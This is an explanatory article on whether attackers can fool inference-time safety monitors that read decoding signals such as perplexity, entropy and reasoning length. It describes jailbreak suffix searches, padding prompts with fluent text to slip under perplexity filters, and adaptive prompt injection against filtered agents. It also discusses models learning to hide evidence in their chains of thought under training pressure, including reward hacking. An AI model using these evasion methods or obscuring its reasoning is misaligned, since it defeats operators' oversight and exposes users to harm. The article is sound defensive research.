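# Can Adversaries Exploit the Decoding Signals That Inference-Time Safety Monitors Watch?

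## What signals do safety monitors read while a model runs, and who could shape them?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and some users look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to comply anyway. Since training does not stop every jailbreak, operators often add a monitor, a system that scores inputs, outputs or reasoning and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

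Some monitors are language models that read the traffic and judge it. Others take much less compute because they use numbers that the monitored model produces largely as a by-product, such as how improbable the input text is, how uncertain the model is about the next word, or how long it reasons before it answers. These numbers are called decoding signals, after "decoding", which means choosing output one piece at a time. Most of the evidence that these signals work comes from traffic that nobody had shaped to fool the monitors. Whether they still work once somebody has a reason to make them look normal depends on how they are produced and who controls the text behind them.

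### From context to token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far (the context), the network computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. These scores are logits, and they can be any real number. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. For a token v with logit u(v):

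p(v) = exp(u(v)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(u(w)) over every token w in the vocabulary.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a four-word vocabulary. After the context "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which makes the text dull and repetitive, so most systems draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The system then adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the computation for the next one.

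Operators usually adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from .44 to .59. At 10, the four words are nearly equal, between .23 and .27. A signal computed from the adjusted probabilities therefore partly reflects the operator's settings.

At every step the model produces a probability distribution over its full vocabulary, but the finished text shows only the chosen token. *SelfGrader* (2026) proposes detecting jailbreaks from logits, and gives as a reason that they keep information about the distribution that the text loses.

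### The formulas

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred:

s(i) = −log p(x(i) | x(1), …, x(i−1))

A token that the model gave probability 1 has a surprisal of 0. At probability 0.5 the surprisal is 0.69 nats, and at 0.01 it is 4.6 nats. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms; some papers use base-2 logarithms instead and report surprisal in bits.

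Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text of n tokens:

PPL = exp( (s(1) + … + s(n)) / n )

If a model gave four observed tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. The average is 1.04, and the exponential of that is about 2.83. Multiplying the probabilities leads to the same answer, because their product is 1/64 and the fourth root of 64 is 2.83. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a random choice among slightly fewer than three equally likely options.

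Perplexity uses the average surprisal per token because the probability of any text shrinks as the text grows, so without averaging, long prompts would always look stranger than short ones. But averaging can also hide a short stretch of strange text. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 3 each and 20 garbled ones with a surprisal of 9. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 37, compared with 20 for the ordinary part and about 8,100 for the garbled part. This is why Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried both a filter on the whole prompt and one that checks it in short windows. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities from models with different tokenizers are hard to compare.

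Entropy describes the distribution before anything has been drawn from it:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary.

Next-token probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.94 nats. Four equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options. The textbook's chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a race of eight horses, where the entropy is 3 bits if all the horses are equally likely to win and 2 bits in a field with strong favourites.

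Entropy is the expected surprisal, and people easily confuse the two. In the 0.7 case, the surprisal is 0.36 if the most likely continuation comes up and 2.30 if any of the others does, but the entropy is 0.94 either way. So a text can have high surprisal where entropy is low, when the model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation and the writer supplies another.

Two papers that both report "entropy" may be measuring quite different things, because the formula applies to any distribution. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) computes token predictions from a layer partway through the network, at each position of the prompt, and tests whether their entropy rises or falls steadily. *TERM* (2026) tracks the entropy of the model's attention (the weights it gives to earlier tokens) while it generates.

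A more targeted signal compares compliance with refusal directly. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep one fixed list of words typical of compliance and another of words typical of refusal. At each step t they average the logits of the ten highest-scoring words in each list and subtract:

S(t) = mean compliance logit − mean refusal logit

A positive margin means that compliance dominates at that step. Log-probabilities work as well as logits here, because log p(v) equals u(v) − log Z, and Z is the same for every token, so log Z cancels in the subtraction. The operator does need the values for the listed words, which an interface that returns only the few most probable tokens may omit. Raw margins also can't be compared across models. Park and colleagues point out that a positive value does not mean the same thing on Llama as on Qwen, two families of openly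 available models, and they calibrate each model separately.

Reasoning length needs no probabilities. Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer, and the signal is just its number of tokens:

L = number of tokens in the chain of thought

The case for monitoring a model's chain of thought rests on how transformers, the most common architecture, compute. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transformer can carry out a long series of dependent steps only by writing intermediate results into the text and reading them back. A hard problem should then leave a long trace, and a suspiciously short trace may mean that the model got its answer some other way.

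A monitor can also score the chain of thought itself, usually by having another language model read it. This takes more compute than counting tokens, but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

### Who writes the tokens

| Signal | Where the operator computes it | What the operator needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
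| Prompt perplexity | On the input | Probability of each prompt token under some language model |
| Entropy | On the input, or at each step of the output | The full distribution |
| Compliance–refusal margin | Once after the prompt, then at each step of the output | Logits or log-probabilities of the listed words |
| Reasoning length | On the reasoning | A token count |
| Content of the reasoning | On the reasoning | The text, and a model to read it |

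The middle column matters most to an attacker. The user writes the prompt, and so directly controls what an input signal measures. The model writes the output and the reasoning, so the user can change signals on those only by finding a prompt that makes the model write something else. For example, to flatten the entropy at the fortieth token of a harmful answer, the attacker needs a prompt that does this and still yields the harmful answer. This is harder than changing an input signal, but the definitions don't rule it out.

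An input signal is ready before the model produces a word, but the operator has to wait for an output signal until part of the answer exists. Park and colleagues' margin is both an input and an output signal, since they measure it once at the end of the prompt and again at every step of the answer.

People other than the user can also shape the input signal. When a model works as an agent and reads web pages or email, some of its context comes from strangers, who may have planted instructions there (an attack called prompt injection).

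### From a number to an alarm

The operator turns a signal into an alarm by choosing a threshold. The whole-prompt filter of Jain and colleagues passes a prompt if its average surprisal is below a value T and flags it otherwise. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A stricter threshold, which for this filter means a lower T, raises both rates.

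*Before the Last Token* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. The probes reliably caught plainly worded harmful requests but missed a substantial fraction of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. Moving the threshold to catch the missed requests would have caused more false alarms on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, so no threshold kept both kinds of error acceptably low.

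Even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because most traffic is harmless. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. How much this matters depends on what the system does after an alarm. Jain and colleagues' filter flagged roughly one in ten ordinary instructions, which they thought untenable if the system drops flagged requests, but they thought the filter might be useful if the system passes those requests to other defences. Korbak and colleagues similarly note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where it is easy to have the model try again.

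To measure a detector's performance without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. If three harmful cases score 9, 6 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 3 and 2, the harmful case scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

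AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones no operator would use, so a monitor can have a good AUROC but a low true-positive rate at an acceptable false-positive rate. AUROC is also calculated as if harmful cases were drawn at random from a fixed set. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so testing against adaptive attackers requires separate methods.

### Cheap, and only loosely tied to harm

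Operators like these signals because they are easy to obtain. The model has to compute logits to produce any text, and the pass in which it reads a prompt can also supply the probability of each prompt token. Computing the margin from the logits takes two averages and a subtraction. Operators don't need to collect labelled examples of attacks or train a classifier on them, and both Park and colleagues and *What Intermediate Layers Know* describe their methods as training-free. *SelfGrader* runs a separate guardrail model, but it takes its verdict from the logits of a small set of tokens.

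Perplexity, entropy and length do not measure harm. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model, so a harmless message full of typing errors can score higher than a fluent request for something terrible. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold, T, at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in ordinary wording, so every one of those requests passes. The filter was meant to catch the gibberish that automated attacks of the time appended to such requests.

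Entropy has the same weakness. *What Intermediate Layers Know* finds that overall entropy is broadly similar for safe prompts and jailbreaks, but its trend across the prompt differs. *TERM* shows that harmless conversations can also trigger its signal, and warns against treating the signal as a yes-or-no verdict on any single case. The compliance–refusal margin is more closely related to harm, since refusal is a response to perceived harm, but it still measures the model's leaning towards certain words. Korbak and colleagues stress that a chain of thought can contain only innocent-looking reasoning while the incriminating part happens unseen in the network's activations.

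OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* defines the monitorability of an observation as how well one can identify particular aspects of a model's actions from it, such as whether they will cause harm. The observation can be any partial view of a system, such as its actions, activations or reasoning. Monitorability can change while the formula stays the same. The old attack strings were improbable because the programs that searched for them had no reason to keep them probable.

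### Pressure from training, pressure from attackers

Such a reason can come from the model's training or from an outside attacker. The two work so differently that evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

Training pressure arises when a model earns more reward for a lower monitor score. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the monitor's score m enters the reward with some weight λ, the program is maximising the average of

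R − λm

where R is the reward for the task itself. A model can lower m by giving up the behaviour that the monitor detects. It can also keep the behaviour and stop producing the evidence, which is obfuscation. The formula gives the same credit for the same drop in m, however it comes about. Where the unwanted behaviour raises R, as in reward hacking (earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task), obfuscation pays better than honesty.

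Training can shape the text a monitor reads without the model planning it or the developer deciding to do it. Korbak and colleagues raise the possibility that models will deliberately evade monitoring, but the training pressures they list are mostly mundane. A developer may reward shorter reasoning to save money, or a certain style, or the absence of offensive content, and each of these acts directly on text that a monitor reads. Other pressures are indirect. Rewarding only the final answer for looking good may also change the reasoning, since largely the same weights produce both. Human raters who can see the reasoning may let it influence their ratings. Even a developer who uses a monitor only to find and fix loopholes in the training tasks is, over several training runs, selecting for models whose loopholes the monitor did not find.

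Two leading developers have also accidentally put training pressure on their models' chains of thought, a signal they wanted to preserve. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the graders in some of the training of recent OpenAI models could see the chains of thought of the models they were scoring. Anthropic had also accidentally graded reasoning while training several Claude models. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood warns that misleading reasoning might make people wrongly believe that poor behaviour was unintentional, and that later models could inherit the habit by learning from earlier models' reasoning. Redwood did not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and noted that the company was not relying much on readable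 reasoning in its case for the models' safety.

An outside attacker can change the input but not the weights. The attacker needs to find only one input that produces the harmful answer while keeping the monitor's score on the safe side of the threshold. The search takes time and queries, and the input it finds may work only on that model with that monitor, whereas behavior trained into the weights is present for every user from then on.

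How hard the search is depends on what the attacker can observe. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to the target model:

- Full access ("white-box"): the attacker has the weights and internal states, and can calculate how any output would respond to a change in the input.
- Token scores ("black-box with logits"): the attacker can send any input and gets back the model's scores for all possible tokens.
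- Generated text only: the attacker can send any input and sees just the finished reply.

At every level they assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, which is the normal assumption in computer security. Two years earlier, Jain and colleagues had argued for assuming a weaker attacker. They called robustness against full access an aspiration and preferred a "gray-box" setting, in which the model's weights and key parts of the defence stay secret. They also limited attackers to 513,000 model evaluations. One good reason they give is that someone who has the weights can simply retrain the model not to refuse, and so doesn't need a jailbreak.

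That reason applies to the model but much less to the monitor. A monitor runs on the operator's machines, where no outsider can retrain it, but its design may well be published. An attacker could realistically know exactly how the monitor works but only be able to send queries to the model behind it, and neither "white-box" nor "gray-box" describes that attacker very well.

The access an attacker needs also varies by signal. An attacker who sees only generated text cannot observe the compliance–refusal margin, but might estimate it on a similar open model. Anyone can measure reasoning length if the service displays the reasoning. Prompt perplexity is in principle the most exposed of the three, because the attacker writes the whole text and can score it on any open model before sending a query. The score will not match the operator's exactly, because models and tokenizers differ, but an attacker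 who stays somewhat below the likely threshold does not need an exact match.

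## Does a perplexity filter hold against an attacker who optimises against it?

Attacks optimised against perplexity filters can now get past them most of the time. An attacker who writes the whole prompt can make it read as normally as they like, but it also has to work as a jailbreak, and in 2023 doing both seemed very hard. The programs that searched for jailbreak strings produced gibberish, and when researchers made them aim for ordinary-looking text as well, the strings mostly stopped working. Attacks that overcame this problem appeared about six months later. It is still unclear how much extra work a filter creates for the attacker.

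### Why optimised strings read as gibberish

Most of this research uses an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. A program searches for the suffix and scores each candidate only by how likely it makes the model to start a compliant answer.

Almost no strings of tokens are readable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. A perplexity of 20 amounts to about 20 options per token, so roughly 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, of those strings look ordinary, which is one in 10⁶⁴. Some of these ordinary-looking strings might work as jailbreaks, but a search that doesn't reward readability has practically no chance of finding one.

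Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used this side effect to build a detector. They generated 1,407 prompts with the GCG program and computed the perplexity of each under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200, except for a group they set aside because the program had left its placeholder text unchanged.

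The harmless prompts varied more in perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas collected about 175,000 from seven sources, including conversations, reading-comprehension questions and requests about code. Most had a low perplexity, but some had perplexities ten times those of the attack prompts. These were typically single words or short phrases, especially ones with foreign words, formulas, program code or spelling mistakes. A short prompt gives the model little context for predicting the next token, and it contains few other tokens to offset an unlikely one in the average.

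GCG attacks and harmless prompts with extreme perplexities differed in length. A GCG prompt contains a full request plus a suffix, so it is never very short, while many of the harmless prompts were. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length in tokens. They scored it with F2, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the first. A plain threshold at a perplexity of 1,000 scored 87.2% on the test data, and the classifier scored 94.2%. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by hand.

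The result is the same with newer models and more realistic traffic, as long as nobody adapts the strings. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) used a one-billion-parameter model to compute the perplexity of real user queries and of 128 strings from a GCG-based method, and perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly. The strings were "fingerprints" rather than jailbreaks. Fingerprints are secret inputs that let a developer prove that somebody has copied a model, and here the person running the filter was the one who had copied it.

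The same study points out that perplexity is the optimal statistic for telling random tokens from text that follows a reference model's probabilities. Suppose that a prompt x of n tokens is either ordinary text or a random draw from a vocabulary of V tokens. The log of the ratio between the two likelihoods is

log [ P(x | random) / P(x | text) ] = n × (average surprisal − log V)

Among prompts of equal length, higher perplexity always means a higher ratio of the prompt's likelihood as a random string to its likelihood as ordinary text. So, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test can catch more random strings at the same false-positive rate. GCG strings are not quite random, but they are evidently close enough for the filter to catch them. An attacker who optimises against the filter produces strings that are far from random, so the guarantee no longer applies.

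### Whole prompts and short windows

How well averaging hides a garbled stretch depends on the length of the prompt around it. If k of the n tokens are garbled, with a surprisal of g each, and the rest have an ordinary surprisal of a, the average is

a + (k/n) × (g − a)

With ten garbled tokens at 9 nats and ordinary text at 3 nats, the numbers come out like this:

| Tokens in the prompt | Garbled tokens | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Perplexity of the worst ten-token window |
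| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | about 400 | about 8,100 |
| 100 | 10 | about 37 | about 8,100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 21 | about 8,100 |

At a thousand tokens the whole-prompt figure is almost down to the 20 of ordinary text. The windowed figure stays where it was.

Perplexity is noisier over short windows than over whole prompts. Suppose that the surprisal of an ordinary token has a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3, and that tokens vary independently. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.3 over 100 tokens and 0.95 over ten. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean is a perplexity of about 49 for whole prompts of 100 tokens, but about 350 for ten-token windows. A long prompt also contains many windows, each of which could trigger a false alarm. Real surprisals are more skewed than this, so real thresholds have to be even higher.

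That slack matters for short strings and for strings that cross a window boundary. If the ten garbled tokens lie half in one window and half in the next, each window averages 6 nats, a perplexity of about 400, which is barely over the threshold. Overlapping windows reduce the boundary problem. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* drops fixed windows and evaluates each token using its own perplexity and information from its context. These refinements locate improbable text more precisely, but they can't detect a string whose tokens are individually probable enough.

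### The verdict of 2023

In September 2023, Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five chat models with six or seven billion parameters. For the windowed filter, they used ten-token windows and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench. They used self-perplexity, which is perplexity computed with the model under attack.

The filters let through at most 1% of ordinary GCG attack prompts on every model. Without a filter, the same attack had succeeded on 96% of requests to Guanaco, 79% to Vicuna and 70% to Falcon. It had succeeded on only 4% of requests to ChatGLM and 12% to MPT, so the filter had few successful attacks to block on those models. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, note that Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal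 phrase such as "I'm sorry", which is a generous definition.

The whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, which is the source of the paper's "one in ten" figure. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16% on Guanaco, so an operator who applied the method to another model would have little idea what false-positive rate to expect.

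Jain and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the filter. They changed the search to reward low perplexity as well as compliance, and tried several weights for perplexity. At a moderate weight, nearly all the strings passed the whole-prompt filter and about 20% passed the windowed one, but the model complied only about as often as it did without a string. At higher weights the attack did even worse.

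The conclusion should have been more cautious, given the results for one variant. Strings of ten tokens, half the usual length, succeeded 52% of the time on average and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. Plain requests with no string had succeeded 5% of the time on Vicuna and 31% on Guanaco. The share of short strings that both succeeded and passed could be anywhere from zero to 32%, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. Even a few per cent would be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

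Jain and colleagues attributed the result to the weakness of the programs that search for adversarial text, not to any special strength of the filter. An attacker targeting an image classifier can change every pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction helps, and a single such calculation may be enough. Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the program has to try whole replacements and run the model on them, thousands of times. They estimated that GCG needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image models. The search failed when it had to satisfy two goals at once.

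On this reading, the defence held only because the optimisers of the day were weak, which the paper says "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." In image classification, attackers who knew about the detectors had already beaten them all, even when the detectors' weights were secret. GCG's failure to find an attack that passes the filter is also weak evidence that none exists, because it had examined only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁶ ordinary-looking 20-token strings counted above.

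### Later attacks get through

Three later studies repeated the experiment with attackers who took the filter into account. Kim and colleagues published theirs in March 2024, and Boreiko and colleagues published *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that October. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that use tools. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with a perplexity filter switched on.

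| Study | Target | Strings not adapted to the filter | Strings adapted to the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0% | 100% |
| Kim and colleagues | Vicuna | 0% | 93% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 76% |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Average of ten models, strongest attack | 0% | 82% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Vicuna agent | 24% | 76% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Llama 3 agent | 22% | 61% |

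The rows are not strictly comparable because each group defined success differently. The middle column shows what a developer would have measured by testing the filter on a fixed set of attacks. On the ten models that Boreiko and colleagues tested, the filter would have appeared to block every attack. But the strongest attack succeeded 89% of the time without a filter, and the filter reduced that by only seven percentage points when the attacker adapted to it.

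Kim and colleagues deliberately chose a harmless target, the "Purple Problem", in which an output is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". With real harms, such as dangerous chemistry answers, people can disagree about what counts as unsafe, and some defences fail because their definition of harm is poor. The purple rule is unambiguous, so any failure must come from the way the defence enforces it. They trained three models with seven billion parameters to avoid the word, and the models avoided it on every ordinary test question. GCG strings made the models produce the word, but a filter of the kind that Alon and Kamfonas had proposed then stopped every one of those strings.

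Kim and colleagues got past the filter without a better optimiser by adding predictable text around the string until the prompt's average perplexity fell. This avoids the difficulty that defeated the attack in 2023, because only the surrounding text has to be fluent and the string can stay as improbable as before. Almost all of the resulting prompts had lower perplexity than any natural prompt in the comparison.

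Kim and colleagues concluded from this that no classifier using perplexity or length could have stopped the attack, which is a little too strong. If nearly all the attacks fall below the natural range of perplexity, a second threshold that flags unusually low values would catch them, at least until the attacker noticed and aimed for the middle of the range. A windowed filter would be harder to evade, because diluting the prompt doesn't change the perplexity of the adversarial string itself. Kim and colleagues tested only whole-prompt filters, so their result doesn't show that windowed filters fail.

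The attack was less effective with the filter and the diluted strings. Llama 2 Chat avoided the word 24% of the time, whereas the trained models had avoided it at most 3.5% of the time when a GCG string was attached and no filter was in place. Almost every diluted prompt had a perplexity in the safe range, so the filter probably flagged few of them. More likely, the extra text weakened the string's effect on the model.

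Boreiko and colleagues did test windowed perplexity. Their attack on Llama 2 7B, which had much more safety training than most models from 2023, succeeded 90% of the time without a filter. With a filter it succeeded 62% of the time, whether the filter used self-perplexity over the whole prompt, self-perplexity in windows or a third measure that the team devised. The filters stopped roughly three attacks in ten on this model, more than their average across the ten models, but windows did not give the extra protection that Jain and colleagues had found.

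The way Jain and colleagues set up their test may be part of the explanation. They pushed the search towards ever lower perplexity, but a prompt only has to stay under the threshold to pass a filter. The operator has to set that threshold well above the perplexity of good prose, because real users send typing errors, code fragments and half-sentences. A string can therefore pass without being fluent in any normal sense.

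### Counting word pairs instead

The third measure that Boreiko and colleagues tested is n-gram perplexity. An n-gram model has no neural network. It estimates how probable a token is from how often it has followed the preceding token or tokens in a large collection of text. For pairs, the estimate is

p(b | a) = count(a followed by b) / count(a)

If "thanks" occurs a million times in the collection and "for" follows it 200,000 times, then "for" has a probability of 0.2 after "thanks", and a surprisal of 1.6 nats. Pairs that never occur need a small probability too, or a single unseen pair would make the perplexity infinite. The rest of the calculation is the same as for any other model.

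N-gram perplexity was meant mainly for comparing attacks. Self-perplexity is poorly suited to this because perplexities from different models are hard to compare, so an attack that passes the filter on two models may not have met the same standard on both. N-gram counts stay the same whichever model is under attack. An analyst can also look up which token pairs in a high-scoring prompt were rare and what sort of text they do occur in, which a neural network's probabilities don't show.

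An n-gram filter looks only at neighbouring tokens, so it cannot detect a passage that is made of common pairs but is nonsense as a whole. Surprisingly, it still held the attack on Llama 2 to 62%, the same as self-perplexity did. An operator who is going to run a perplexity filter anyway could get similar protection from a lookup table with a fraction of the computation.

### Filters on what an agent reads

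A perplexity filter can also screen the emails or product reviews that an agent reads, before the agent acts on them. Zhan and colleagues tested this on 100 cases in which an attacker had planted an instruction in the result of a tool, such as a message the agent had fetched. Some instructions would harm the user directly, for instance by making a payment. Others aimed to steal data, and these attacks counted as successful only if the agent both collected the data and sent it away, which is a stricter test than checking that the response doesn't contain "I'm sorry".

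The filter flagged none of the planted instructions when they stood alone, because its threshold was set at the highest perplexity among those same cases, just as Jain and colleagues had done with AdvBench. A planted instruction in plain English is not improbable text. The filter flagged 65% of cases with an ordinary GCG string attached, and 1% with an adapted string.

Even the 65% is well below the near-total detection reported in 2023. Tool results tend to be longer and more varied than the one-line requests in AdvBench, so dilution and a looser threshold probably both contributed to the drop. If so, a perplexity filter is weaker on the text an agent reads than on chat prompts, even before anyone tries to evade it.

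The adapted strings also succeeded more often against a filtered agent than plain instructions did against an unfiltered one. The rates were 76% versus 56% on the Vicuna agent and 61% versus 9% on the Llama 3 agent. A team that installed the filter, tested it with a few public strings and then trusted the agent with more would have ended up worse off.

Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the agent and the filter, and tested one defence at a time. They acknowledged that several detectors together could be harder to beat. They did not establish how often the filter would interfere with benign tool results. A real attacker could estimate the filter's score using an open model. Getting the adversarial string to work on an agent whose weights are secret is harder, but that difficulty does not come from the filter.

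### What the filter still costs an attacker

Attackers need more computation to pass the filter. Boreiko and colleagues measured the computation behind their attacks on Llama 2 in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. The median was 3.4 × 10¹⁶ without a filter, 5.2 × 10¹⁶ with the n-gram filter (about one and a half times as much), and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ with the self-perplexity filter (about seven times as much).

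A sevenfold increase in computation adds little time for an attacker with modern hardware. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second. At that speed, the attack that needs the most computation takes roughly 12 minutes. Real programs run well below the peak, so the true figure might be an hour, which would not deter a determined attacker. Some of the difference between the two filters may also come from how candidates are scored, because self-perplexity requires running a large model while n-gram scoring only requires looking up counts. The attack had the same success rate against both filters, which suggests that neither made working strings much rarer than the other did.

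By 2026, attackers were passing the filter by a wider margin. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), which tested four models, the perplexity threshold that accepts nine in ten real user requests is between 245 and 536, depending on the model. The attack prompts average between 44 and 105, about a fifth of the threshold on each model, and take 5 to 37 minutes to produce. An operator can't close this gap by tightening the filter, because it already rejects one in ten real requests.

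All such figures are upper limits on the computation an attacker needs to get past a filter, because each comes from one search program and a better program would need less. Jain and colleagues recognised this in 2023, when they proposed judging defences by how much computation they force an attacker to use and asked whether anyone could prove a minimum for a given defence. Such a proof would be much more useful than another measurement, since it would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

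Researchers have also begun measuring security by the resources an attack requires. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the computation used in each step of an attack, including any by a second model that rewrites prompts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker can expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of the requests in a harmful field. The estimate depends on the price of a query, how many candidate jailbreaks work, and how much testing it takes to confirm that one works reliably.

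A perplexity filter can also be measured by how much it adds to the attacker's costs. If a query costs one cent and one candidate in a thousand works, the attacker expects to spend about $10, excluding reliability tests. If the filter stops nine out of ten of the candidates that would have worked, the expected cost rises to about $100. That may deter somebody who wants one answer to one question, but over ten thousand uses of the same jailbreak it comes to one cent per use. Heavy reuse does carry a risk for the attacker, because an operator who finds the string once can block it by simple matching.

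The filter is therefore only modestly useful. It needs very little computation, stops people who copy a GCG string unchanged from a public collection, and makes attacks somewhat harder for everyone else. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, describes perplexity detection as an early method that is limited to unreadable suffixes. Developers have since moved on to classifiers that assess a prompt's meaning, and then to language models that reason about the user's intent. These need more computation, but they examine something closer to harm than perplexity is.

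Many attackers will not need to optimise against the filter, because a jailbreak written in fluent prose passes it unaltered. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector at five thresholds on 3,000 records of such attacks, and the detector flagged none of them at any threshold.

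## When can harmful text look statistically ordinary?

Harmful text can look ordinary to a monitor that measures wording if the harm comes from what the text asks for. The fluent jailbreaks in *Breaking the Assumptions* are an example. The perplexity detector flagged none of them, but this result is weaker evidence than it appears.

In a 2026 audit, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested 100 jailbreak prompts on six openly available models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts came mostly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and used role-plays, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar devices. Of the study's 3,000 records, 346 were successful jailbreaks. Before inspecting the results, the team wrote down the assumption behind each of six published defences and the pattern they expected in the data if that assumption was wrong. For the perplexity filter,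 they predicted almost no detections at any threshold, and that prediction held.

The 3,000 records cover only 600 distinct conversations, from 100 prompts and six models, with each conversation repeated for five thresholds. The 346 successes therefore represent about 69 distinct ones, and two models, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4, account for about 63 of those. The five thresholds also amount to a single test. They were 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, apparently as multiples of a baseline, and a prompt that stays below 2 also stays below the other four. The audit shows that these prompts were not far more improbable than the baseline, but a lower threshold might still have caught some of them.

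Pratap and colleagues go further and conclude that the attacks had lower perplexity than the average harmless prompt, so no threshold could catch them without also blocking most harmless prompts. But they give no perplexity figures for harmless prompts. And if attacks did cluster below most harmless prompts, a second threshold for low values could catch them, as with the diluted prompts of Kim and colleagues. Perplexity would be useless only if attacks and harmless prompts had the same distribution of scores.

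Nobody had adapted the prompts to the filter either. Their writers were trying to get past a model's refusal training and happened to use ordinary sentences. Alon and Kamfonas had already found that their detector missed hand-written jailbreaks, so the audit confirms a known gap with more prompts and newer models. The gap comes from a mismatch between the filter and the attack, not from an attacker optimising a suffix for low perplexity.

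Checking short windows would probably not have helped, because these prompts seem to have no unusual stretch. Another defence in the audit deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the harm were in a suffix, the filter would label some versions safe and others unsafe. Across 1,800 records, with up to half the prompt deleted, the filter gave all versions of each prompt the same label.

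The audit also tested a conversation monitor against attacks that spread a harmful goal over four turns. The monitor scores each turn for harmfulness and keeps a running total:

G(i) = max(0, G(i−1) + ℓ(i))

Here ℓ(i) is the logarithm of how much more likely the score of turn i is in an attack than in a harmless conversation. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 4, turns with ℓ values of 1, 1.5 and 2 raise an alarm at the third turn, while turns with values of −0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4 leave G at 0.5. Statisticians call this rule CUSUM. For a given rate of false alarms, its worst-case delay in detecting an attack is close to the shortest possible, but only if attack turns increase G on average. An attack made up of polite questions may not do so.

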